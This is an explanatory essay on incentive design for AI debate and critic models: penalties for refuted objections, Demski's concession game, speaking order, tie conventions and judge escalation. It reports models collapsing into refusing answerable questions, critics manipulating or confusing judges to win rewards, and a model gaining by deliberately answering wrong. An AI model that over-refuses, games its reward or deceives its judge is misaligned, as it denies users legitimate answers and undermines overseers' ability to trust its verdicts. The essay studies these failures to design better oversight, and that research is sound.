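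*Replication Markets* (2020) describes a way to estimate the error rates from many people's predictions on many questions. This method is promising for forecasters, who can't change what they are forecasting. But a critic writes the argument the judge rules on, so it can raise the error rate b after the designer has measured it. The correction will then reward the critic too much for false alarms.

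### Scoring critics against each other

Another approach scores each critic against what other critics report, without using the judge's verdict. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) includes a two-agent example that is easy to adapt to reviewing. Half of all answers are sound, and both critics find nothing wrong with those. In each flawed answer, exactly one critic, chosen at random, finds the flaw. A critic that finds a flaw therefore knows that the other missed it, while a critic that finds nothing should think there is a two-thirds chance that the other found nothing either.

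Each report thus implies a forecast of the other critic's report, and a quadratic scoring rule closely related to the Brier score rewards accurate forecasts. A critic that has found nothing scores 5/9 on average if it says so and 1/3 if it invents a flaw. One that has found a flaw scores 1 if it reports it and 7/9 if it stays silent. Honesty therefore scores 2/9 more in both cases, and the designer can multiply all the scores until this difference outweighs anything the critic would gain by lying.

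Bergemann and colleagues present the result as a benchmark because its assumptions are strong. The designer must know what a critic with given findings believes about the other critics, and different findings must lead to different beliefs. Rewards must also be free and unlimited in size, which is more plausible for software than for people.

A further problem with manipulative critics is that honesty is a critic's best strategy only if the other critic is honest. Suppose that, in the same example, one critic alleges a flaw in every answer and the other never does. The accuser earns 1 every time and would earn only 7/9 by staying silent. The silent critic earns 1/9 and would earn −1 by joining in. Neither can gain by changing its behaviour, so this arrangement is stable too, although the reports carry no information about the answers. Bergemann and colleagues prove that honesty is stable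 but leave ruling out other stable outcomes to future work.

They also show that a biased reviewer can do more harm when it has more discretion. In another example, an agent should choose an action that matches some true value between 0 and 1, and the human's loss is the square of the error. Suppose the agent overshoots by 0.3 5% of the time and is otherwise accurate, while its monitor would like it to overshoot by 0.1. If the monitor can only approve the agent or impose a fixed default, the human's average loss is 0.0045. If the monitor can set the agent's rewards, it steers the agent to overshoot by 0.1 every time, and the loss rises to 0.01. Letting the monitor set rewards becomes the better of the two arrangements once the agent overshoots more than about 11% of the time. By the same logic, a critic that can only object or abstain has less room to impose its own bias than one that also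 sets the size of the proposer's penalty.

### What models learn from a penalty

These calculations assume that the critic chooses its best move. A critic trained by reinforcement learning learns that move only gradually, if at all. Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on trivia questions with Chow's payoffs. Enough of the questions were hard that answering everything lost points on average. Within ten training steps, on 500 questions that the model could reliably answer correctly, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When forced to answer those questions, it still got 94–97% right.

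The model had learned to refuse questions of all kinds, because penalties on hard ones also made it less willing to answer easy ones. Once it had almost stopped answering, it received almost no rewards or penalties to learn from. The usual safeguard, a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, weakened at the same rate as this feedback. The average reward still rose towards zero, so the training curve looked like steady progress. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. A critic whose early objections mostly fail could easily collapse in a similar way.

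Training can also change the effective penalty. One popular method divides the rewards for a group of attempts by how much they vary. If one attempt in the group answers and the rest abstain, the division cancels the size of the penalty, so losing 4 has the same effect as losing 1. A designer who chose c = 4 so that the critic would attack only above 80% confidence would then be training it to attack above 50%.

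Che and colleagues addressed this by making the model answer every question and state its confidence, and by applying the threshold only after training. They combined the Brier score with a larger reward for being correct, because with the Brier score alone a model can gain by deliberately answering hard questions wrong and confidently predicting that it will be wrong. On the same mixture, the small model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

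A critic could do the same by always naming the likeliest flaw and giving a probability that it is real. But the extra reward would have to go to objections the judge upholds, which brings back the critic's motive to manipulate the judge. Che and colleagues limit their claims to answers a program can grade, and warn that a language-model judge that gives credit for hedging would weaken the result.

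Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trained a critic that could abstain. The proposer wrote a program or declined to, and the critic either wrote a test meant to make the program fail or stayed silent. Both were copies of a 7-billion-parameter coding model. In their theory, the critic gains g for a catch, loses c for a false alarm, and loses a further k whenever it intervenes, so it should intervene when the chance of a flaw exceeds (c + k)/(g + c).

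A successful critic may remove its own incentive to keep looking for flaws, because as the proposer improves, flaws become rarer and more of the proposer's answers fall below that threshold. In a run with one fixed set of rewards, the critic was abstaining 99.7% of the time a little over halfway through training, and the proposer's remaining errors went unchallenged.

Agarwal and colleagues had more success when a controller switched between eight sets of rewards during training. The share of wrong programs the proposer submitted fell from 62% to 29%, while it stayed near 60% under fixed rewards. Much of the drop came from the proposer declining more tasks. It mostly declined tasks it would have failed. When the researchers made it attempt them, 86% of its programs failed, compared with 58% across all tasks. Each result comes from a single run. The controller also chose rewards by running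 programs against known tests, so it is not yet known whether the method works with a judge that the critic can fool.

For such cases they propose sending a random share of unchallenged answers to the judge and penalising the critic for any flaw the judge finds. Suppose the judge is perfect, g = 1 and c = 2, the judge reviews one unchallenged answer in ten, and the penalty for a missed flaw is 10. The critic's threshold then falls from two thirds to one half. But the judge has to find the flaw without the critic's help, so the check will be weakest for subtle flaws.

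A penalty for missed flaws can also make a critic object too often. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trained a model to accept or reject programs, with and without an extra penalty for accepting a faulty one. On hard problems, 81.0% of the programs the model accepted with the penalty were correct, up from 77.8% without it. But the model accepted only 62.9% of the correct programs, down from 76.7%. In adversarial review, this would mean many more objections to good answers and only slightly fewer missed flaws.

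When the correct answer is known, a designer can set a separate reward or penalty for each outcome. *Critique-RL* (2025) found that when critics were rewarded only for what happened to an answer after their criticism, they became either too timid to change wrong answers or so aggressive that they spoiled right ones. *ReCrit* (2026) gives its largest reward for correcting a wrong answer, its largest penalty for spoiling a right one, and a smaller reward for leaving a right answer right, so restraint is also rewarded. A judge open to manipulation could not apply this scheme reliably, because it would sometimes mistake a spoiled answer for a corrected one.

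### Whether critics know their chances

Even with a reliable judge, a penalty works only on a critic that can estimate its chance of winning. Prasad and Nguyen tested this ability in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025). They held 60 three-round policy debates between ten language models and asked both debaters to bet privately on their chance of winning after each speech. The two sides' chances must add up to 100%, so accurate bets would average 50%. The average bet began at 72.9% and rose to 83.3% by the end. In 61.7% of debates, both sides finished at least 75% confident.

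Differences in ability do not explain this, because models that debated copies of themselves also grew more confident, from 64.1% to 75.2%. When Prasad and Nguyen told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their confidence still rose from 50% to 57.1%.

With g = 1 and c = 2, a critic that believes it has a 73% chance of winning will attack. If its real chance is 50%, it loses half a point per attack on average. The penalty then fails to deter it, and the judge has to deal with many weak objections. The debaters were models from 2024 and early 2025 that were not trained for debate, so the exact figures may not hold for current critics.

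A model may also have a roughly accurate estimate of its own confidence but not act on it consistently. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, an open-weight model from Google, abstained more often when its confidence was low or the stated threshold was high, as it should. But it gave its confidence too little weight, since a one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

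Training with real penalties would probably remove much of this overconfidence, since a critic that keeps losing points learns to attack less. But the critic would be learning from the judge's rulings, so it would get better at predicting which objections win. If false objections often win, better calibration will make it more manipulative.

### How OpenAI tuned its code reviewer

OpenAI faced the same trade-off in a product, an automated reviewer that comments on proposed changes to code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they wanted each comment to maximise

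P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

This is the critic's calculation, but it also counts the developer's time. Suppose a bug would take an hour to fix later, checking the comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. The comment is worth making if the reviewer is more than 37.5% sure. If the bug would take only ten minutes to fix later, the comment is never worth making, however sure the reviewer is. Trębacz and colleagues accordingly note that a correct remark about a typo in someone's private notes can do more harm than good.

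They accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Developers can adjust this balance by instructing the reviewer to report anything from only the most certain and critical problems to as many findings as possible. OpenAI had already built an adjustable trade-off into CriticGPT, an earlier code critic described in *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*.

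Authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is evidence that many comments are worth reading, but it doesn't measure how many are correct, since an author may edit sound code to satisfy the reviewer or ignore a valid warning. The figure also leaves out bugs that the reviewer did not report.

Changing the threshold trades missed bugs against false alarms. When the reviewer could read the whole codebase and run code, it caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms. The better evidence made its judgments more accurate, which changing the penalty alone cannot do.

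Trębacz and colleagues would use a different balance when training a model to write code. They want checkers used in training to catch as many mistakes as possible, and they accept oversensitivity because false alarms do not take up a developer's time. But they warn that a model trained to satisfy such a checker may become overly cautious. Frequent false alarms about correct code also weaken the training signal.

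## Conceding, counterattacking and having the last word

Penalties for failed objections are simplest when the judge rules once and the dispute ends. In a longer exchange, a critic who receives a good answer to an objection can concede or attack the answer. Under the rules Irving and colleagues proposed, a human judges the whole debate at the end, so conceding usually means losing. A critic with nothing true left to say therefore does better by continuing to argue, and if it speaks last, nobody can answer it.

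The alignment researcher Abram Demski (2020), in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, proposed a game meant to make conceding the better choice.

### How the game works

One player opens with an answer, and the two players take turns responding. The exchange may stop at random after each turn, with a probability the designer sets, and it also stops when neither player has more to say. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new statement would decisively refute the previous one if nobody answered it. If so, the speaker earns 1 point and the other player loses 2 points. A player who concedes, or whose statement fails to convince the judge, scores 0 for that turn and keeps any points already won or lost.

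In Demski's example, somebody finds a $100 bill and asks how to spend it. The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that bans pets, and recommends taking donuts to work every day instead. This convinces the judge, so the second AI earns 1 and the first loses 2. The first then replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat donuts. This convinces the judge too, so the scores reverse, and the second AI concedes.

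Both players finish on −1. If the second AI had conceded at once, both would have finished on 0, so it lost a point by attacking. The first AI also lost a point, even though it answered the attack. The penalty that deters a critic leaves an honest proposer worse off whenever a critic attacks anyway.

### Why the penalty must exceed the reward

Let k be the number of points a player loses when the opponent refutes it, and d the probability that the exchange stops after any given turn. Suppose a critic has a false refutation that would convince the judge, and the proposer would be sure to answer it. The critic earns 1 point immediately and loses k if the exchange continues, so the attack is worth

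1 − k(1 − d).

With k = 1 the attack is worth d, which is always positive, because the proposer's answer only takes back the point the critic has just won and the exchange sometimes stops before that answer. A player who has just lost a point therefore always gains on average by trying to win it back, however dishonestly. With k = 2 the attack is worth 2d − 1, which is negative whenever d is below one half. If the exchange has a one in ten chance of stopping after each turn, the critic loses 0.8 points on average by attacking and nothing by conceding. Any k above 1/(1 − d) makes attacking worse than conceding.

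This works only if the scores accumulate. In a contest with a single verdict, a player who is far behind loses nothing by lying again. In Demski's game, another lie loses a player the same number of points whatever the score, so a player who has lied once has no reason to keep defending the lie.

The proposer may not always find the answer, however. If it finds one with probability r, the attack is worth

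1 − kr(1 − d).

The table shows this value when the exchange stops after one turn in ten.

| Chance that the opponent finds an answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 |
| 75% | 0.33 | −0.35 | −1.70 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| 25% | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

A penalty of k = 2 deters a critic whose opponent finds the answer three times in four, but not one whose opponent finds it only half the time. The critic keeps the point it earned for the attack, so it loses only k − 1 points overall if the attack is refuted. With k = 2, it gains one point if the objection stands and loses one if it doesn't, so it should attack if the objection is more likely than not to stand, as in the one-shot rule with equal stakes.

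The same formula applies to a true refutation, where r is the chance that the opponent finds a false reply that convinces the judge. If opponents can answer 80% of false refutations and can talk the judge out of 30% of true ones, any k between about 1.4 and 3.7 deters the false ones and leaves the true ones worth making. If opponents can talk the judge out of 60% of true refutations, the range shrinks to between 1.4 and 1.9, and a penalty of 2 deters honest critics too. Demski roughly estimated that lying had to be more than twice as hard as telling the truth. Strictly, the condition should compare the easiest lie with the hardest true refutation, which makes it much harder to meet.

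### When good arguments also have convincing rebuttals

Demski assumes that every bad argument, including a bad rebuttal, has a rebuttal that would convince the judge. He adapted this from a hypothesis by Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, that whenever an outcome would violate a person's values, there is some way to explain to that person why. Demski asks what it would mean for an argument to be bad in a way that nobody could describe. The assumption is plausible, but it guarantees only that a rebuttal exists, and r depends on whether the opponent can find it.

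Demski imagines a judge who is capable but easy to mislead. The judge could check the length of a salesman's route, but approves any route described as "peaceful" or "democratic" without adding up the distances. The later turns give the other player a chance to point out such mistakes. Irving and colleagues instead assumed a judge with no such weaknesses, and used the extra turns to reach the harder problems in PSPACE. Demski claims only that his game covers NP, and leaves PSPACE open.

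Now suppose that every good argument also has a convincing but false rebuttal. Honesty is still an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. An honest opponent would concede to a true refutation but answer a false one, so a true refutation is safer. However, if the opponent attacks everything, true and false statements are equally vulnerable, and the game has other equilibria in which honesty has no advantage.

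Demski compares this situation to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player can gain 1 point by making the other lose 2, except that the players alternate and either can leave. A player who distrusts its opponent has good reason to leave before its losses mount. Vojtěch Kovařík, whose analysis Demski was answering, had warned that the players might gain by ignoring each other's flaws if their payoffs weren't strictly opposed.

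Early concessions are also hard to interpret. An honest critic concedes immediately when the answer is right, so a developer can't tell from the length of the debates alone whether critics agree with the answers or are avoiding the risk of challenging them. Short debates give the players little practice at later turns, when they must learn to refute false objections. Demski expects this to slow training only a little, because a critic still gains by speaking up when the proposer plays badly.

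Developers could create some of the missing practice. For each problem, Kenton and colleagues chose a turn at random, had the model play once up to that point, and then sampled several responses for that turn. This trained the model on every turn, including the rebuttal. In Demski's game, developers would also have to supply false objections for the proposer to answer, because critics that concede at once don't produce any.

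### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, later one of Kenton's co-authors on the DeepMind study, argued in the comments on Demski's post that ordinary zero-sum scoring already rewards honesty under the same assumptions. If false rebuttals eventually run out and the debate is long enough to reach that point, the honest player wins by making a statement that nobody can convincingly answer. Arguing to the end doesn't help a dishonest player win.

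Demski replied that false rebuttals might never run out, in which case whoever speaks last wins. A player who has lost on the merits then has about an even chance of winning by continuing and no chance by conceding.

Shah answered that if every statement has a convincing rebuttal, no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. Nothing in the game would distinguish an honest statement from a dishonest one, so for any honest strategy there would be a partly dishonest one that does equally well. Shah expected the players to settle into a pattern where either the first says something, true or not, and the second concedes, or they rebut each other until the debate stops.

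The penalty of 2 can make a wrong answer more likely to go unchallenged. Suppose the critic knows why the proposer's answer is wrong, but the proposer can find a convincing false reply 60% of the time. If the exchange has a 10% chance of ending after each turn, exposing the flaw is worth 1 − 2 × 0.6 × 0.9, or −0.08. The critic therefore concedes, and the wrong answer stands. With a penalty of 1, exposing the flaw would be worth 0.46. Demski agreed that this was "really bad". He accepted that the chance of a successful false rebuttal would have to be below 50% in every case, which he called "a pretty high bar".

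In an edit to the post, Demski conceded that he had given little argument for preferring non-zero-sum scoring. He had wanted the larger penalty to stop a dishonest player from arguing forever. But if a dishonest player can argue forever, the judge cannot tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one, and if the dishonest player can't, zero-sum scoring may be enough. Demski preferred to assume something in between, that convincing lies may always exist but are harder to find during training than honest replies.

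### What is left of the proposal

A penalty of 2 therefore doesn't guarantee honesty. But Shah's argument is about players who always make the best move, and models in training don't. Penalizing refuted objections would make the quibbling that Kenton and colleagues observed less rewarding, as long as proposers could usually answer it. This is a reasonable case for a penalty during training, though its right size still depends on how often opponents can answer true and false objections.

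Scoring each turn separately also makes what a player earns for a statement depend only on the judge's ruling on that statement and on the reply. Training can then reward a model for dealing honestly with the current point, rather than for steering the debate towards a favourable position several turns later.

Demski's game also allows both players to be honest. In an ordinary debate, if the first player gives the best answer, the second has to argue for something worse. A player with nothing true to say in Demski's game can concede. Demski imagines a tool that could detect when a model is planning to deceive. If developers used it to punish deception in an ordinary debate, one side might have nothing left to do, but in Demski's game they could punish deception by either player. However, if the rules require each player to give its own answer before conceding, a second player facing an excellent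 first answer may still have to lie.

### Making concession a real option

A critic's concession must be final. Ending a critic's part in the debate once it agreed with a solution would have stopped the critics that agreed and then denounced the solution in their closing statement. The drawback is that an honest critic could not raise a flaw it noticed after conceding.

Many debate experiments leave out concession. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) told debaters they were not allowed to concede or abandon their position. Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to try its hardest to argue against the critique in its rebuttal, and rewarded the rebuttal according to the same verdict as the original solution. A proposer that recognised a valid objection would have gained nothing by admitting it.

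A debater can concede a small point without losing the debate. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, describe rules they developed at OpenAI while people debated physics puzzles. In each round, both debaters make a short argument and then object to parts of the other's. Each debater can either challenge an objection or concede it and add it to their own argument. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the final round wins the debate.

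One of their puzzles is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. Suppose one debater argues that the level stays the same because the meltwater exactly fills the space the ice had taken up below the surface, and the other objects that the trapped air weighs something too. The first can concede this and keep the rest of its argument, because the weight of the air is far too small to matter. A critic takes a bigger risk by making a false objection, since the other side may challenge it and the whole debate may then depend on it.

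### Who should speak last

With a fixed number of turns, the order of speaking can matter more than the truth. Suppose the judge uses Demski's scoring and any player can convincingly rebut any statement. The player with the final turn attacks, because nobody can reply. The player before it expects this attack and concedes. The player before that can therefore attack safely, and the pattern alternates back to the first turn. If the critic has the only turn after the answer, it attacks every answer, right or wrong. Adding a closing turn for the proposer makes the critic always concede, and adding one more turn for the critic after that makes it always attack.

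Real judges are harder to persuade than this, so the size of the advantage has to be measured in experiments. Carro and colleagues had four language models debate 145 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, with a less capable model as the judge. When the second speaker could read and answer the first speaker's argument in each round, it won significantly more than half the debates in five of the six pairings.

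Some of this advantage may have come from the experiment's design. Carro and colleagues told the first speaker that the judge held views opposed to its own, and let it choose a side. It often switched to the side it expected the judge to prefer, which left the second speaker with the side the first had originally favoured. But the judge had no instructions to hold those views. The second speaker may have won partly because it was arguing the side that language models find more convincing.

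People may even favour the first speaker. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 participants read six-turn debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second and so had the last word. So they chose the first speaker about 60% of the time, whether that speaker was right or wrong. But the experiment used only four stories, and the order of the sides never changed within a story, so the difference may reflect the stories themselves.

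Wells and colleagues suggested simultaneous closing statements, which prevent either side from having the last word alone. Carro and colleagues used simultaneous statements in every round of their 2026 study, and also swapped the order of the arguments to reduce any advantage from being read first or second. But either player can still make a false claim in the final round, and nobody will answer it. For that round d is 1, so a convincing lie is worth a full point, however large the penalty.

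Giving the proposer the last turn protects right answers from objections that a critic invents at the last minute, and it helped the weakened judge in the DeepMind experiment. But it also lets a proposer with a wrong answer dismiss a true objection when the critic can no longer reply. A chance to reply is useful only if the player answers what its opponent said. Liu and colleagues found that manipulative rhetoric moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it, even though the other side also had a rebuttal. However, they added the rhetoric without changing the other side's turns, so that side had no chance to expose it.

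With random stopping, a player never knows whether its turn is the last, so it has to allow for a reply. However, the exchange will sometimes stop just after a convincing lie. If the exchange has a 10% chance of stopping after each turn, a false refutation has a 10% chance of going unanswered, and an exchange in which nobody concedes lasts ten turns on average. Lowering the chance to 2% makes unanswered lies rarer but raises the average length to fifty turns, and the judge has to rule on each one. An occasional unanswered lie may be tolerable in training, where it affects one reward among thousands. It is harder to accept when somebody will act on the verdict, so it would be safer then to let the proposer answer before the judge decides.

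## Ties: what happens when the judge cannot decide

The judge may still not know which side is right after both have finished arguing. Debate rules often call this a tie, but the word covers three different situations.

When Wells and colleagues let both debaters propose a solution, the debaters often proposed essentially the same one. They then agreed if the rules allowed it, and otherwise argued about superficial or irrelevant details.

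Sometimes the evidence can't settle the question. In the discussion under *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski asked what Plato ate for lunch two days before he met Socrates. If it was fish, no argument available today could show it. Shah replied that a debater should say that nobody can tell, or guess from what ancient Greeks usually ate, and challenge the other side to do better. So the judge can often decide such a case by ruling for the side that admits how little anyone knows.

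Sometimes the evidence settles the question but the judge can't follow it. This is the dangerous case, because either the critic or the proposer can cause it alone by confusing the judge. Neither can create an agreement by itself or change what historians know about Plato.

A judge who is unsure may not know whether the evidence is weak or the debaters have confused them. One partial test is to present the same case in a different order. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied JEV, a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but no explanation. JEV compared 1,850 pairs of answers, then compared them again with each pair reversed. It changed its verdict on 95 pairs, and its confidence reached 90% on only three of those. The order of two answers has no bearing on which is better, so a verdict that changes with the order suggests that the judge is confused. A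 judge who is equally unsure both times could be confused or facing weak evidence.

The rules should give agreement its own outcome, since it is easy to recognise. If they treat agreement as a tie and count ties against the critic, a critic that confirms a correct answer loses as badly as one that attacks it and fails, so it might as well attack.

### Who gains from confusion

Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The table compares four ways to treat a case that the judge cannot decide.

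| Convention | Critic gets | Proposer gets | Who gains by confusing the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the payoff | 0 | 0 | Whichever side expects to lose |
| Count the tie against the critic | −1 | 1 | The proposer |
| Punish both | −1 | −1 | Neither, but a side that is sure to lose risks nothing |
| Discard the case | nothing | nothing | Whichever side expects to lose |

Suppose a critic attacking a sound answer has a 20% chance of winning with an honest argument. Its expected payoff is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If a tie scores 0, the critic can do better by trying to confuse the judge, even if the attempt sometimes fails. If it confuses the judge with probability s and loses otherwise, its expected payoff is −(1 − s), which is better than −0.6 whenever s is above 40%. More generally, confusion has the higher expected payoff when it is more than twice as likely to work as an honest argument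 is to win.

A critic that can abstain for a payoff of 0 has no reason to start a dispute the judge cannot decide, since a tie would earn it no more than abstaining. But in a constant-sum game, the proposer usually wins when the critic abstains, so the critic gets −1. A critic that objected in good faith and then heard a convincing reply can no longer abstain, so unless it can concede with little penalty, its best remaining option is to confuse the judge.

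Splitting the payoff does have an advantage when both debaters must answer at the same time. Demski had assumed that they would avoid giving the same answer, because then neither could win. He later accepted that each would rather draw than lose with a worse answer, so both can give the best answer they know. Shah also suggested letting the judge say "I don't know", in which case the debaters would either split the reward or get nothing, so that the judge never has to guess. Demski doubted that this would help much, because people are easy to manipulate with dishonest arguments. A judge who believes a false argument has no reason to say "I don't know".

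If ties count against the critic, the critic in the example gets −1 for confusing the judge and has no motive to do it. Scotland's old "not proven" verdict put the burden on the accuser in the same way, by acquitting the accused. The drawback is that the proposer now gains by being obscure. If the proposer's answer is wrong but clearly written, the critic exposes the flaw 90% of the time, so the proposer expects 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. If the wrong answer is confusing, the critic wins 40% of the time, the judge is undecided 50% of the time and the proposer wins 10% of the time. The proposer then expects 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so it gains on average from a wrong answer. With a split payoff it would expect 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, so it would still do better by being obscure but would lose on average.

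Counting ties against the proposer would bring the tangled answer back to −0.8. But a critic could then win against any correct answer by confusing the judge, which is worse than a split. It seems better to leave the burden on the critic and let it object that an answer is obscure. Demski would allow something like this, since he thinks a critic should earn points for showing that the proposer has stated an answer without arguing for it. The judge would still have to decide whether a clearer answer was possible, because a critic could call any difficult proof obscure.

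### Punishing both sides

If both sides lose whenever the judge is confused, neither can gain by causing confusion. Vojtěch Kovařík argued that this rule would also silence honest critics. He imagined a debater who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Kovařík expected the debater to speak up if confusion meant a draw, but to keep quiet if it meant a loss for both sides.

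His figures work for an evenly matched debate. Suppose the critic has a 50% chance of winning if it keeps quiet, and a 55% chance if it raises the flaw and the judge isn't confused. By raising the flaw, the critic wins 49.5% of the time, loses 40.5% of the time and confuses the judge the other 10% of the time. If both sides get 0 when the judge is confused, the critic's expected payoff is 0.09 from raising the flaw and 0 from keeping quiet. If both sides get −1 instead, its expected payoff from raising the flaw is −0.01, so it keeps quiet.

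The result depends on these assumptions. A critic whose initial chance of winning was below 45% would still raise the flaw, because it would probably lose the debate anyway. If the penalty for confusion were 2 for each side, no critic would raise it. But if the 5% were a gain in the critic's overall chance of winning, and confusion only replaced losses, raising the flaw would benefit the critic even if confusion counted as a loss for both sides. Kovařík's warning therefore applies most strongly to penalties for confusion that are harsher than an ordinary loss.

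Demski replied in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* that this is an argument against an extra penalty for unclear debates, and that his game has no such penalty because an unconvincing statement scores 0. A critic loses nothing by raising a true objection that the judge can't follow, and gains nothing by trying to baffle the judge. But the statement under attack also survives, so a proposer can avoid the two-point loss by being obscure, just as it can when ties count against the critic.

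A narrower penalty could target evasion instead of confusion. In the same discussion, Demski suggested that the judge might assume a player is lying if it repeatedly dodges a question. A judge can notice this without understanding the whole dispute. The penalty would rarely hurt a critic who can explain its objection when asked, but it would hurt one who is sure an answer is wrong and can't say where.

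### Ties in trained debates

There is very little evidence about what trained debaters do when ties are possible. Kenton and colleagues report in a single sentence that their preliminary runs with draws, like those with a fixed critic, did about as well as training without a critic, or worse. Their conclusion is about fixed critics, and they don't explain why draws failed. They also don't report the payoffs for a draw, so the result can't show which convention was at fault. It gives some reason to doubt that adding a draw will improve a debate by itself, but supports little else.

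The main experiments had no draws, but a divided judge had much the same effect as a split payoff, because each side earned its share of eight votes. Suppose a quibble raises the chance of each vote going against a correct answer from one in eight to three in eight. The critic's average reward then rises from 0.125 to 0.375, even though it still usually loses the vote. If the critic instead received 1 for winning at least five of the eight votes and 0 otherwise, the same quibble would raise its average reward from almost nothing to 0.14, assuming the votes were independent. A majority rule would therefore cut the critic's gain from the quibble by nearly half, but it would also give the proposer a noisier signal, which averaging the votes was meant to avoid.

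Wells and colleagues gave their judge three possible verdicts instead of two. They were later unsure whether they had defined the verdicts well for these debates, and thought that changing the definitions might reduce judge hacking. This is plausible, because their critics kept complaining that solutions fell short of a complete proof, and whether that complaint should defeat a solution with the right answer depends on how the verdicts are defined. Their performance measure also credited the judge only for accepting a correct solution or rejecting a wrong one, so the third verdict always counted as a mistake. Nobody has yet published a comparison of the four conventions in which only the treatment of ties changes.

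### What disappears with the undecided cases

Discarding undecided cases favours whoever confused the judge. Suppose a critic attacks 100 correct answers and would win 20 of the disputes. If it confuses the judge in 60 of the 80 it would have lost, only 40 decided cases remain. The critic's success rate rises from 20% to 50%, even though the judge has upheld no more objections.

Undecided cases distort the proposer's record in a similar way, even if nobody is trying to confuse the judge. Imagine 800 clear answers, of which 90% are right, and 200 tangled ones, of which half are right. The true accuracy is 82%. If the judge decides every clear case but only a quarter of the tangled ones, the proposer's accuracy on the 850 decided cases appears to be 88%. In training, the proposer would also face few penalties for mistakes in tangled answers, so it would have little reason to stop making them.

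Statistical guarantees for judges that abstain cover only the cases they decide. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, had language models judge answers to factual questions and give a verdict only when their uncertainty was below a threshold. Using cases with known answers, they chose the highest threshold that kept a cautious estimate of the error rate among accepted verdicts within a limit. The estimate was cautious because a sample can contain unusually few errors by chance. If a judge makes 5 errors in 100 accepted verdicts, for instance, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 10%, so the method uses 10% rather than the observed 5%.

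The guarantee also assumes that later cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. That is reasonable for a stream of trivia questions but much less so for a critic in training, which will learn to make objections that leave the judge wrong and confident. The developer would have to keep resetting the threshold with new labelled disputes, including some from the latest version of the critic.

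Badshah and colleagues point out that abstaining wastes cases that more evidence could settle, so their judge searches the web before it abstains. With the permitted error rate set at 20%, their largest judge accepted about 45% of its verdicts on one set of trivia questions without searching. If the judge is still unsure after a search, the system is designed to send the case to human review, but the study skipped that step and excluded those cases.

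### When to ask a stronger judge

Sending a tie to a stronger judge costs money, but it can remove the critic's incentive to confuse the first judge. Suppose the critic in the earlier example, which has a 20% chance of winning before the first judge, would have only a 5% chance before a stronger one. Its expected payoff is −0.6 if the first judge decides and −0.9 if the stronger judge does, so forcing a tie makes it worse off. Counting ties against the critic would also deter it from causing confusion, but would reward proposers for being obscure. A stronger judge, by contrast, is more likely to recognize that a convoluted answer is wrong.

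Whether this is worth the fee depends on how much the stronger judge would improve the verdict. Let e₁ be the chance that the first judge's best guess is wrong, e₂ the chance that the stronger judge is wrong, L the cost of a wrong verdict and F the stronger judge's fee. Escalating is worthwhile when

(e₁ − e₂)L > F.

Suppose the first judge would be wrong on half of the undecided cases and the stronger judge on 15% of them. If the stronger judge is a language model that costs 1.2 cents per case, escalation is worth the money whenever a wrong verdict costs more than about 3.5 cents. If it is a human expert who charges $50 per case, the threshold rises to about $143. A wrong medical recommendation may cost that much, but one wrong reward among thousands in a training run rarely does.

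The fee of 1.2 cents is roughly what Li and colleagues paid per verdict for OpenAI's GPT-6, set to use little reasoning. JEV cost 277 times less. They accepted JEV's verdict when it was confident and otherwise used GPT-6's. Where JEV was at least 90% confident, it was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 was right 94.4% of the time, so paying for GPT-6 would not have improved accuracy. On 1,610 new pairs, they sent 31% to GPT-6. This combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much.

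The savings were smaller on harder material. On two new sets of questions, where JEV alone was 14 points behind GPT-6, the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy but escalated 74% of pairs and saved only a quarter of the fee. No critic argued over the pairs in these tests. A critic that can make the judge unsure can also increase the share of cases escalated, up to the point where the developer pays for both judges every time.

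If having the stronger judge review every undecided case is too expensive, a developer could send it a random one in five and give each result five times the weight. On average, the totals would match those from a full review, so this also corrects the bias from discarding undecided cases. The training signal would be noisier, but the critic would still lose on average by causing confusion.

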